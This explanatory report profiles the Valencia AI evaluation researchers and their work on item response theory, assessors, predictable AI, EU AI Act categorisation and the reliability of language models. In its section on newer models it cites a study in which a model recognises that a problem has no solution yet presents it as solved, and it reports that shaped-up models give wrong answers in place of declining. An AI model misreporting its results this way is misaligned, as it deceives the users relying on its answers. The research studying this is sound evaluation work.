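# Researchers of the VRAIN AI evaluation group in Valencia and their later careers

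## Who are the AI evaluation researchers in Valencia?

The AI evaluation researchers in Valencia are a small group of computer scientists at the Universitat Politècnica de València (UPV), a public technical university in eastern Spain. AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do, how reliably it does it and what risks it poses. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor who also holds a post at the University of Cambridge, leads the group. Much of its work is on predicting where an AI system will fail.

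The AI evaluation researchers in Valencia come mostly from a team inside Extensions of Logic Programming (ELP), one of eight research groups at the Valencian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence (VRAIN), which is part of the UPV. None of the eight groups has evaluation in its title, and "the VRAIN AI evaluation group" is a description of these people, not the name of a unit. VRAIN counts 176 researchers in total, although the UPV gives 114 in *Institut Universitari Valencià d'investigació en Intel·ligència Artificial*. ELP specialises in proving that programs and security protocols behave correctly. VRAIN's *Extensions of Logic Programming* lists "Robust Evaluation of AI Capabilities" as one of the group's eight research lines, alongside cryptographic protocol analysis and image processing.

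### From readable rules to AI systems

The team inside ELP is DMIP (Data Mining, Machine Intelligence and Inductive Programming). It is older than VRAIN, which ELP has belonged to since 2019. DMIP dates its start to 1997 and its consolidation as a group to 2000.

DMIP first worked on inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning in which a program takes facts and produces logical rules that a person can read. The team wanted to extend the method to related programming languages. Its first system, FLIP (1998–2001), learned short programs from examples. A second, SMILES (2001–2002), learned decision trees, which are series of yes-or-no questions that lead to an answer, and took into account that some mistakes are more serious than others.

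That concern with costs led towards evaluation. A classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) can do well on average and still make costly mistakes, so its builders need to know which errors it makes as well as how many. *Data Mining and Inductive Programming* (2009), a set of slides about the DMIP team, lists a paper on this subject as the team's most cited. In that 2002 paper, Cèsar Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Peter Flach of the University of Bristol showed how to grow decision trees using the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. The slides also list the evaluation of artificial intelligence among the team's research areas, and a newly funded project on "anytime intelligence". That project produced software for testing machine intelligence, which DMIP dates to 2010–2012, and by 2016 the team was applying statistics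 from human testing to machine learning. The team remained interested in readable models, and some members still work on data science and on black-box classifiers.

### Who belongs to it

Hernández-Orallo is the link between these periods. His book *The Measure of All Minds* (Cambridge University Press, 2017) treats the evaluation of people, animals and machines as one subject, and it won a PROSE Award from the Association of American Publishers in 2018. His main post, by his own account, is at Cambridge, where he is Director of Research at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and he describes himself as a professor on partial leave from the UPV. The UPV confirmed the Cambridge post on 7 July 2026, when it announced in *European AI Law* (2026) that he would join the scientific panel of the EU AI Act. The panel's 60 experts serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month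 terms. They advise the EU AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose AI models, and can alert it to systemic risks. VRAIN (2026) still described him as one of its researchers on 5 November 2026, when it reported that he had received Spain's national computer science award.

The other permanent staff are Ferri, María José Ramírez-Quintana and Fernando Martínez-Plumed, an associate professor. DMIP already listed all three as members in 2009. Recent doctoral researchers include Wout Schellaert, Yael Moros-Daval and Behzad Mehrbakhsh. Lexin Zhou started publishing with the group as a student and soon became the first author of some of its most prominent papers.

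Several regular co-authors never worked in Valencia. John Burden, Lucy Cheke, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Danaja Rutar and Konstantinos Voudouris listed the Leverhulme Centre as their affiliation on joint work. Cheke is a psychologist, and the partnership borrows much from the testing of humans and animals. The connection predates Hernández-Orallo's present post. ELP lists a project on types of artificial general intelligence and their risks, which he and Ó hÉigeartaigh led from their two universities between 2018 and 2021. He and Ó hÉigeartaigh also worked with Cheke, Martínez-Plumed and the psychometrician Bao Sheng Loe to propose a measure of generality for natural and artificial intelligence (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021).

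Many of the papers also list ValgrAI, the Valencian Graduate School and Research Network of Artificial Intelligence. It is separate from VRAIN, but a researcher can belong to both, as Hernández-Orallo, Ferri and Mehrbakhsh do. ValgrAI also hosts the International Programme on AI Evaluation, a course that Hernández-Orallo started.

### Success, one instance at a time

These researchers share a complaint about average test scores. If a model answers 80% of the questions in a test correctly, a hospital or law firm that wants to use it still needs to know whether it will get the next case right. They could judge that from the average only if failures were spread evenly across all cases, which they seldom are. The group therefore studies how models perform on each instance, meaning a single item in a test. For example, "712 + 123" is an instance of the addition task.

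Instances differ in difficulty, which is how hard an instance is. Researchers can estimate it from people's judgements, from test results, or from features of the task such as the number of digits in a sum. For the estimate from test results the group took over item response theory, a statistical method from human testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. In its common two-parameter form, the chance of success is

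P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the instance's difficulty, and a is the instance's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. If a = 1 and b = 1, a system of ability 2 has a chance of 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. A system of ability 0 has about 0.27, and one of ability 1, equal to the difficulty, has 0.5. If a rises to 3, the chances for abilities 2 and 0 become about 0.95 and 0.05, so one answer gives much better evidence of which system is stronger.

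The researcher estimates θ, a and b from a table of results, with one row for each system and one column for each question, by searching for the values that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. A question that only the strongest systems answer correctly gets a high b. A question that weak systems answer correctly and strong ones answer incorrectly gets a negative a, which is often a sign that the answer key is wrong.

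The method is limited for prediction in two ways. It estimates difficulty only for questions that systems have already attempted, so it cannot rate a user's new question. Using a single θ for each system also assumes that questions have the same order of difficulty for every system, but a model may be excellent at algebra and poor at spatial puzzles.

An assessor avoids both restrictions. It is a separate model that predicts whether an AI system will succeed on a given instance. Its builders collect past instances, record each one's features and whether the system succeeded, and train an ordinary machine-learning model to predict the outcome from the features. The assessor then estimates the probability of success on a new instance. It does not have to solve the problem itself, and it can often make its prediction before the system runs.

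### The common programme

The fullest statement of the researchers' shared aims is a position paper with fifteen authors, seven of whom list VRAIN as an affiliation. A first version, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), circulated for more than two years before the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the final text in January 2026. In the final version, *Predictable artificial intelligence* (2026), Zhou, Casares and colleagues argue that developers should put predictability ahead of performance.

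Their main illustration uses six imaginary self-driving cars. Each successfully completes 62.5% of its journeys, so a table of averages would rank them equally. But one car's failures depend almost entirely on how winding the road is, and another's on fog, so a passenger can decide whether to get in by looking at the map or out of the window. Two other cars fail in patterns that neither feature explains with a simple formula, so passengers have little information beyond the 62.5% average.

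The researchers want to predict validity, their word for any measurable outcome that people care about, mainly correctness and safety but also fairness, energy use or response time. This doesn't require forecasting everything a system will do. For a self-driving car, it is enough to predict whether the car will arrive safely, without predicting each turn of the steering wheel. This narrower aim makes the programme feasible and separates it from research that tries to explain a system's inner workings. The programme also includes forecasts at larger scales, up to what the whole field will be able to do in several years, though most of the worked cases concern single instances.

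Zhou and colleagues define the unpredictability of a system as the lowest expected error that any predictor from a chosen family can reach. The choice of family matters because a car whose movements can't be predicted with a simple formula may be predictable with a richer one. Some error remains whatever the family. If a system succeeds 70% of the time by pure chance, the best forecast is 0.7 every time. The Brier score, a common measure of error, is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). The lowest expected Brier score for this system is therefore 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

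People are the first of three candidate predictors. They already make informal predictions whenever they decide not to trust a chatbot with something, but they aren't good at it. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which participants forecast an AI system's successes with a Brier score of about 0.25, against 0.15 for a well-calibrated predictor. Answering "50%" every time also gives a score of 0.25. The participants judged the system as they would judge a person, distrusting it after one slip on a question that looked easy and trusting it too much after one success on a hard question.

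The system can also estimate its own chances. In an early test with four GPT-3 models, their self-estimates were slightly more accurate than an outside assessor's. Zhou and colleagues still prefer the assessor, partly because a self-estimate usually requires running the model first, which costs money. Later training on human preferences can also spoil a model's calibration, the match between its stated confidence and its real success rate. They also see a conflict between asking a system to do well and asking it to grade itself.

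The case for outside assessors rests partly on results from the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition in which software agents faced tasks like those psychologists set for animals. Predicting success from one overall rate for every agent and task gave a Brier score of 0.248. Using each agent's own success rate improved the score to 0.176. A model that also used the features of each task reached 0.148, and one with only three features (the reward's size, distance and position) reached 0.154. The researchers stress that a few well-chosen features are enough, but most of the improvement came from knowing which agent was playing rather than from the features of the task.

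An assessor needs results for each instance, which developers often do not publish. It can also use almost any other informative data, such as how other systems did on the same question or ratings of what a task demands. The time a human expert needs for a task is one such measure. In HCAST, a set of software and cybersecurity tasks for AI agents, the chance of success falls along a smooth S-shaped curve as that time increases. This is the item response formula again, with the logarithm of human working time in place of difficulty.

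An obvious weakness of the programme, which its researchers acknowledge, is that a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. Predictability is useful only alongside some level of performance, and the right balance between them depends on the use. In the Animal-AI results, an entry called Sparklemotion was more accurate than one called Juohmaru but much harder to predict, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that a user might reasonably prefer Juohmaru. This is plausible for a delivery robot that can turn down a job, but less so where every case needs an answer, because knowing that a system will fail helps only if someone or something else can take over.

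Their numbers are also less careful in places than their formal framework suggests. In an example about sending customer complaints to one of five departments, they say that a system choosing at random has 20% accuracy and 20% predictability. By their own definition, its predictability should be at least 80%, because an assessor that always predicted failure would be right four times out of five. The error does not affect the main argument, which relies on earlier experiments, as the paper contains no new data.

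Some of the funding for this work comes from the industry whose products it examines. According to the paper's acknowledgements, an OpenAI grant to a Leverhulme Centre programme on predictable AI supports Hernández-Orallo's research. Open Philanthropy and the Valencian and Spanish governments also provided funding.

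## What have Fernando Martínez-Plumed and Cèsar Ferri contributed, and where do they work?

Fernando Martínez-Plumed and Cèsar Ferri both teach at the UPV and often publish together. Martínez-Plumed studies how hard individual instances are and has applied this work to European AI policy. Ferri started working on AI evaluation earlier, with classifiers for which some mistakes are more serious than others.

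### From the UPV to the Joint Research Centre and back

According to UPV's *Fernando Martínez Plumed*, he earned all his degrees there: a computer science degree in 2009, a master's in software engineering in 2010, a diploma in engineering business management in 2011 and a doctorate in computer science in 2016. His thesis was about general-purpose systems that learn incrementally.

He then worked as a project officer and researcher at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, while remaining a member of DMIP and VRAIN. The exact dates are uncertain. His expert contract for HUMAINT, the Centre's project on how AI affects human behaviour, has a 2018 number. Underline's *Fernando Martínez-Plumed*, a speaker profile for a workshop talk in September 2020, lists the Centre as his employer. By 2022, *Robustness Testing of Machine Learning Families using Instance-level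 IRT-Difficulty*, by Fabra-Boluda, Ferri and colleagues, listed the UPV as his only affiliation, so he probably returned between September 2020 and 2022.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes him in its profile *Fernando Martínez-Plumed* as an associate professor at the UPV and a member of the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures. It also credits him with a key role in developing and reviewing the EU AI Act. There is no public sign that he changed post in 2026, but the undated profile doesn't show whether he still held it that year.

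### What makes an instance hard for a classifier

In the year of his doctorate, Martínez-Plumed and three co-authors won the best paper award at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence for applying item response theory to classifiers. In the work of Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues, in *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, classifiers take the place of people sitting an exam, and instances take the place of questions. The same team, Martínez-Plumed, Prudencio and colleagues (2019), in *Item response theory in AI*, later published a longer study. Its experiments covered 12 real datasets and one artificial one, with 128 classifiers from 11 families of algorithms, according to Cardoso, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Data vs classifiers, who wins?*

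The researchers wanted to fix a gap in simpler measures of difficulty, such as the average error rate. Suppose that only 10% of classifiers get an instance right. If they are the best 10%, the instance is hard but solvable and is a good test of a classifier's quality, but if they are a random 10%, a correct answer is weak evidence of quality. The average error rate is the same in both cases. Item response theory distinguishes them because it estimates discrimination as well as difficulty.

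For the 2016 paper, the team trained 128 classifiers, from decision trees to neural networks, on nine datasets. They recorded the classifiers' answers only on instances held out from training. They also added seven artificial classifiers, including one that is always right, one that is always wrong and three that guess at random.

In one dataset, Cassini, the researchers deliberately corrupted 20 of the 200 points, which fall into three classes. The method gave those 20 points a negative discrimination and the other 180 a positive one.

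Weak classifiers do better than strong ones on instances with negative discrimination. One of the 20 had an estimated difficulty of about −1.0 and a discrimination of about −1.57. The item response formula gives a weak classifier with an ability of −2 an 83% chance of success on it, and a strong one with an ability of 1 about a 4% chance. The strong classifier follows the real pattern in the data, but its answer counts as a mistake because the instance is mislabelled.

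Negative discrimination can have causes other than a wrong label. Some instances in Heart-Statlog, a real dataset of 270 heart disease cases, had negative discrimination although nobody had deliberately corrupted the data. Most lay in regions where the other class dominates. Some may be mislabelled, but others may be correctly labelled patients who look unlike most people with the same diagnosis. The method cannot distinguish between the two, so deleting these instances could remove sick patients who look healthy, whom a hospital would particularly want to know about.

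Oddly, many ordinary classifiers received higher ability estimates than the classifier that was always right. It received a lower estimate because it had matched even the labels that strong classifiers usually miss. Once the researchers removed the instances with negative discrimination, it ranked highest and the always-wrong classifier ranked lowest. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues therefore suggest that removing such instances could make comparisons between classifiers more reliable, but they are more doubtful about removing them from training data.

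The guessing parameter in their version of the formula also lost its usual meaning, which is the chance that even a very weak test-taker gets the answer right. In an exam with four options per question, that chance would be 0.25. For four of the Cassini instances, the parameter ranged from almost 0 to 0.71, with no connection to the number of classes. The researchers concluded that it only gives the curve more freedom to fit the data.

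They also proposed plotting a classifier's accuracy against difficulty, and called the plot a classifier characteristic curve. For the heart data, they sorted the instances with positive discrimination into six groups by difficulty. Every classifier except a random one did well on the two easiest groups. On the hardest, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) got 83% right, a neural network 81% and a support vector machine 78%. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar known cases, was best on easy and medium instances but second worst on the hardest. Anyone who could estimate the difficulty of a new case could use these curves to pick a classifier for it.

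These difficulties depend on the pool of classifiers, so the same instance can look harder or easier if the pool changes. Fitting the model can also fail when there are many instances. Cardoso and colleagues, drawing on the 2019 study, recommend using fewer than 1,000, but the software failed on one of their own datasets that had fewer than 500.

The method has spread to other kinds of test. Cardoso, Prudêncio and colleagues applied it to 60 datasets from OpenML-CC18, a standard collection for comparing classifiers. They rated only about 10% of the datasets as really difficult and found that half the collection was as useful as the whole for evaluating algorithms. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo used the method on game-playing agents, counting a game as a correct answer if the agent matched or beat human performance. A related model, *β³-IRT* (2019), replaces right and wrong answers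 with the probability that each classifier gave to the correct class. *Novel Applications of Item Response Theory for Analysing Data Set Complexity* uses 509 whole datasets as the "questions", an extension that the 2016 paper had left for future work.

### From benchmarks to jobs

At the Joint Research Centre, Martínez-Plumed studied the progress of AI as a whole. His publications from those years include reports on how to define AI and how close its technologies are to practical use, written for AI Watch, the European Commission's programme for monitoring AI.

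Martínez-Plumed also wrote *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* with Pablo Barredo, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hernández-Orallo. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2021. It followed a 2020 workshop paper by the same four on the scientometrics (quantitative study of research) of benchmarks. Who works on a benchmark affects how its results should be read. If the best score stops rising, the problem may be hard, or researchers may have moved on.

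The work on occupations had a larger team, with Songül Tolan as first author. *Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI* came out as a Joint Research Centre working paper in 2020 and in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021. Few jobs involve tasks that resemble AI benchmarks, which makes direct comparison hard, so Tolan, Martínez-Plumed and their co-authors used cognitive abilities to link the tasks in each occupation to the benchmarks. This link can suggest where AI may affect work, but whether an employer adopts AI also depends on costs, law and whether the system is reliable enough.

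### When a model counts as general-purpose

Martínez-Plumed returned to cognitive abilities in two reports on the EU AI Act. The Act's obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. It defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", but gives no test for either. Its explanatory text suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) should qualify if it was trained on a large amount of data in a particular way.

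Between September 2024 and June 2025 the Joint Research Centre ran a pool of 15 outside experts to work on gaps like this one. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, propose to measure what a model can do. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo are the other two authors. They started from 14 cognitive abilities, drawing on theories of human intelligence and on Tolan's adaptation of them for AI. To spare developers some of the work, they reduced the list to four domains:

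- attention and search
- comprehension and compositional expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

They recommend testing each domain with ADeLe, which rates what tasks demand and profiles AI models' abilities on matching scales. The evaluator then compares the results with human performance and combines the four domains into one measure of generality.

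The method of combining domain scores can decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. If a model scores 0.9 in three domains and 0.1 in the fourth, its ordinary average is 0.70. Its geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, is 0.52. Its harmonic mean, which weighs low scores most heavily, is 0.30. With a pass mark of 0.5, the model is general-purpose by the first two measures but not by the third. Burden and colleagues considered all three means but did not choose one or set a pass mark. They argue that these choices depend on context and need regular revision. They designed their approach to stay relevant for only about two years.

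They also wanted a method that is hard to manipulate. This is difficult because a developer that hopes to avoid the Act's obligations would benefit from a low score, whereas developers usually want a high one.

Providers also keep changing their models, so regulators need to know when a modified model counts as a new one. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), by the same team of four, proposes judging this by how much the model's behaviour has changed. If a provider only makes the same computations run more efficiently, the behaviour stays the same, so the model doesn't count as new by this criterion.

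The direct way to measure a change is to test both versions and compare either their ability profiles or their answers to individual instances. Comparing individual answers can reveal more. Two versions might each answer 80% of questions correctly but fail on entirely different ones, so that one is right and the other wrong on 40% of the questions.

Such testing is expensive, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest estimating the change from the provider's modifications, for example from how much computation or data it used for fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). This works only if those quantities predict changes in behaviour, and the researchers call for experiments to test whether they do. They know of no technique that can guarantee in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model, and they doubt one will arrive soon. They see no objective point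 at which an altered model becomes a different one, so they leave the threshold to policymakers.

Both reports give their authors' opinions, not the Commission's. According to the Joint Research Centre (2025), the experts' work did inform the Commission's guidelines on the scope of providers' obligations.

### Ferri and the cost of mistakes

Ferri is a professor in the UPV's Department of Computer Systems and Computation, according to his official university page. The page is undated but fairly recent, since it lists him as an organiser of a 2026 conference, IJCLR. An older UPV biography lists him as an associate professor. He has also been the computer science school's assistant dean for relations with companies since 2009. ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers, lists him as a member. He joined DMIP in 1999 and received his doctorate in 2003 for applying declarative programming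 languages, in which the programmer describes the result rather than the steps, to machine learning.

In 2009 Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and R. Modroiu experimentally compared 18 measures of classifier performance. According to a summary by Cardoso and colleagues, different measures can lead to different conclusions about the same classifier, depending on the dataset, and some are preferable when one class is much rarer than the other or when there are few instances.

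Accuracy and the total penalty for errors can rank classifiers in opposite orders. In an invented example, 10 of 100 patients have a disease, and the penalty is 10 points for missing a sick patient and 1 for a false alarm. A classifier that always answers "negative" is right 90 times, but it misses all 10 sick patients, for a penalty of 100. Another classifier raises 14 false alarms and misses one sick patient. It is right only 85 times, but its penalty is 14 + 10 = 24. Accuracy ranks the useless first classifier higher because it counts every mistake equally.

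This conclusion doesn't require exact weights for each kind of error. If a miss is as bad as m false alarms, the two classifiers' errors are as bad as 10m and 14 + m false alarms. The second classifier is better whenever m is above 14/9, or about 1.6. A hospital that can't quantify the harm of a missed diagnosis can probably still agree that it is worse than 1.6 false alarms.

ROC analysis, one of Ferri's main research interests, is a way to study such choices before knowing how serious each kind of mistake is. It plots the share of positive cases that a classifier catches against the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags. The always-negative classifier is at (0, 0) because it flags nobody. The other one flags 14 of the 90 healthy patients and catches 9 of the 10 sick ones, which puts it at about (0.16, 0.90). Neither position depends on how serious the mistakes are or how common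 the disease is.

Costs and frequencies matter later, when someone has to choose a classifier. Suppose the same two classifiers now screen a population in which only one person in 100 is sick. Per 100 people, the always-negative classifier misses one case, for a total cost of 10. The other is expected to raise about 15.4 false alarms and miss 0.1 cases, for a total cost of about 16.4. The always-negative classifier now has the lower total cost.

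Most classifiers give a score rather than a yes or no, so the user can also change the score at which to raise an alarm. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the user in this example should raise an alarm whenever the probability of disease is above 1/11, or about 9%, because at that point a miss and a false alarm have the same expected cost. The usual default threshold of 50% would miss many patients even though checking them would have a lower expected cost.

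Moving the threshold from one extreme to the other traces a curve through the ROC plot. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The area is useful when nobody yet knows where the system will run, but it averages over thresholds that a particular user might never choose. Ferri's page also has software for Brier curves, which plot a classifier's loss across operating conditions, so users can look up the loss under the conditions that apply to them.

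### When people have to check the answers

Ferri and Martínez-Plumed have also written about the whole process of data science, of which training a classifier is only one part. In 2020, with Lidia Contreras-Ochando, Peter Flach and four others, they reviewed CRISP-DM, the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining, which divides a project into six phases, from understanding the business problem to putting the result into use. The "trajectories" in the review's title, *CRISP-DM Twenty Years Later: From Data Mining Processes to Data Science Trajectories*, are the more varied routes that data science projects take. Some of the same researchers had earlier proposed a version of CRISP-DM that accounts for changes in context, such as a new population of patients.

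One laborious part of such projects is data wrangling, or getting messy data into a consistent form. The DMIP team first tried to automate it with inductive programming, its original speciality. Gonzalo Jaimovitch-López, Ferri, Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and Ramírez-Quintana then tried language models, in a paper published in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2023. With few-shot inference, a user can put a few examples of the desired conversion in the prompt, such as dates rewritten in one format, and have the model convert the remaining data.

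It saves labour only if supplying the examples and any inspection of the results take less effort than doing the job by hand. *A General Supply-Inspect Cost Framework* (2024), by the same five researchers, addresses this.

Ferri's earlier reasoning about costs applies directly here. In another invented example, a model gives 100 answers, of which 15 are wrong. Each missed error costs 10 units, and checking an answer costs 1 and always catches the error. Checking nothing costs 150, and checking everything costs 100. If the user checks only the 30 answers in which the model has least confidence, and those contain 12 of the errors, the total is 60, with 30 for the checks and 30 for the three missed errors. Better examples in the prompt might also reduce the number of errors, and adding them at a cost of 5 would lower the total if they prevented even one missed error.

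Selective checking reduces the total only if the model's confidence is informative. If it were no better than chance, the 30 answers would contain only 4.5 of the errors on average. The total would be 135, and the user would do better to check everything.

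## What did Lexin Zhou publish with the group, and where did that lead?

Lexin Zhou began working with the DMIP team in January 2022, while still an undergraduate at the UPV, and had published two first-author papers in *Nature* by April 2026. The earlier paper examines whether language models became more reliable as they grew. The later one presents ADeLe, which compares what tasks demand with what AI models can do. Zhou is now a doctoral student at Princeton University.

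### From Valencia to Princeton

According to the December version of Zhou's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), Zhou studied data science at the UPV from 2019 to 2023, with Hernández-Orallo as adviser, and finished top of the year. Zhou's first research there was medical and included grouping COVID-19 patients by likely severity. Zhou then worked as a research assistant with DMIP from January 2022 to May 2023, and again from August to November 2024.

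The August version of Zhou's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists an expert contract on AI evaluation with the Joint Research Centre in July and August 2022. Zhou then red-teamed models (looked for ways to make them misbehave) as an independent contractor for OpenAI from September 2022 to March 2023 and for Meta in early 2024. After a summer internship at Cambridge's Kruger AI Safety Lab, Zhou took a master's degree in computer science at Cambridge in 2023–24 under Andreas Vlachos, on an Open Philanthropy scholarship.

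Zhou joined Microsoft Research in November 2024 to work with Xing Xie, and started a doctorate at Princeton on 2 September 2025. Zhou's personal web page names Peter Henderson as adviser and Tom Griffiths as a close collaborator. The latest confirmation that Zhou is at Princeton is from April 2026, when the supplement to *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) listed Zhou under the same affiliation as Henderson. There is no public sign of a move since.

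### Rejecting questions before the model runs

During the first spell in Valencia, Zhou wrote *Reject Before You Run: Small Assessors Anticipate Big Language Models* with Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo, Ferri and Schellaert for a 2022 workshop. It was Zhou's first paper on assessors, and is about using a small assessor to predict which questions a much larger model will fail on. A user can then save the cost of running the large model on those questions.

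In an invented example, a large model would get 30 of 100 questions wrong. An assessor rejects 25 questions, including 20 that the model would have got wrong. The model answers the other 75 and gets 10 wrong. Its error rate falls from 30% to about 13% and the running cost falls by a quarter, but the user loses five correct answers.

### Did bigger models become less reliable?

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024), published in *Nature*, examined whether users could tell which questions a language model would get wrong. The researchers tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten GPT models from OpenAI (including two builds of GPT-4), ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open scientific project. Some were "raw" models, trained only to continue text. Developers had "shaped up" the others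 with further training, for example on instructions or human feedback. LLaMA and BLOOM include raw and shaped-up versions of the same models, so the researchers could separate the effect of this training from the effect of size.

The questions came from five domains:

- addition, with numbers of 1 to 100 digits
- anagrams of 3 to 20 letters
- geography, such as finding the largest city within a given distance of another
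- science, from basic to graduate level
- transformations of information, such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order

The researchers put each question to the models in 15 natural wordings and collected about 4.2 million answers.

They also ran two surveys of people, mostly non-experts. The first compared how hard people expected questions to be with how well they did on them. The researchers used the results to choose a simple indicator of difficulty for each domain, such as the number of carries in a sum, and converted it to a score from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores about 35, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" (quoting) scores about 50. In the second survey, people judged whether the models' answers were correct.

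The first of the paper's three measures, difficulty concordance, is how closely a model's errors follow how hard questions are for humans. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 60 and nothing above it has perfect concordance. A model that solves 60% of questions at every level may have the same average, but users can't tell from a question's difficulty whether to trust its answer. The tested models did make more errors on harder questions, but almost none had a range of easy questions without errors. The main exception was GPT-4 in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% on the easiest questions in any domain, after a correction for guessing in science. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions.

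Task avoidance covers refusals, evasions and replies that don't answer the question. The researchers counted these separately from wrong answers because a user can easily see that a model hasn't answered. Suppose an early model gets 40 of 100 questions right, avoids 50 and gets 10 wrong, while its successor gets 60 right, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. The successor is more accurate, but it gives a wrong answer to 35 of the 40 questions it doesn't get right, compared with 10 of 60 for the early model. The real shaped-up models likewise avoided far fewer questions and gave more wrong answers, and avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4. Models generally didn't avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones.

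The third measure, prompting stability, is the chance that an answer stays in the same category when the wording changes. The researchers calculated it separately for correct and other answers, averaged the two and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 100. For example, a model might answer four questions in two wordings each, getting two right both times, one right once and one wrong both times. If someone picks one of its five correct answers and then draws a wording of the same question at random, the chance of another correct answer is 0.9. For its three wrong answers, the chance of another wrong answer is about 0.83. The average is 0.87, or 73 on the rescaled measure. Shaped-up models were more stable than raw ones, but some wordings that worked well on hard questions produced more errors on easy ones.

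People often accepted the models' wrong answers as correct, even on questions they could recognise as hard. Such mistakes were rare only on easy sums and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. In AlphaGalileo's press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert concluded that supervision by users was not the solution. The researchers instead suggested training models on data about what people find difficult and teaching them when to decline to answer.

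The paper's title overstates its findings, since the larger, shaped-up models were more accurate and more stable. In August 2024 the paper was still titled *Scaled-up, Shaped-up, but Letting Down? Reliability Fluctuations of Large Language Model Families*, and "fluctuations" describes the results better.

Science Media Centre Spain published reactions from outside experts. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, who leads a research group on AI and data at the UOC, called the paper "very interesting and well-worked". Another expert commented on its fixed list of models, which is hard to avoid in a study of this kind. The list was already old by publication and left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also released dozens of examples of the same problems in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples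 show that the problems persisted, but because they are anecdotes, they can't show how common the problems were.

### What newer models do

Models have improved greatly on easy questions since then. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and close variants of a question. The best result was GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

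Some of this drop is arithmetic, because a model with an independent 97% chance of answering each question correctly would get four in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had failed, so it probably overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and the 2024 study used only text. On text, the models are therefore much closer to the error-free range that Zhou and colleagues looked for. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 text questions that are easy for people, originally stated that people outperform every tested model, but that statement is now crossed out.

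How hard people find a problem is still a useful guide to whether models will fail on it. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people and models on 160 items. People's accuracy was 84.6% on items that at least three-quarters of the models got right and 48.7% on items that at least three-quarters failed.

Language models still don't always decline to answer when they should. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) found that a model may recognise that a problem has no solution but present it as solved anyway. This is arguably worse than the failures in the 2024 study, because the model already has the information it needs to decline.

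The evidence on rewording is mixed. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested 15 models on 2,365 easy questions in 32 formats, which varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of examples. It found that accurate models can still be unstable. Estimates of question difficulty from a single format had a reliability of at most 0.65 (1 would be perfect), so estimates based on one set of test results may be unreliable. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), by contrast, people answered reworded questions about values consistently about 85% of the time, one model about 90% and eight other models 100%. Because questions about values have no correct answer, this shows only that the models are consistent.

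### How ADeLe works

The 2024 study needed a different indicator of difficulty for each domain, because an indicator such as the number of carries in a sum doesn't apply to anagrams. ADeLe uses the same scales for every text task. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues first described it in a 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and *Nature* published the final version in April 2026. A Microsoft grant programme supported the work, according to Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance*.

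The method starts with 18 rubrics, which are written instructions for rating what a task demands. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. Each rubric has levels from 0 to 5+, with three example tasks per level. In one example, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look may be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

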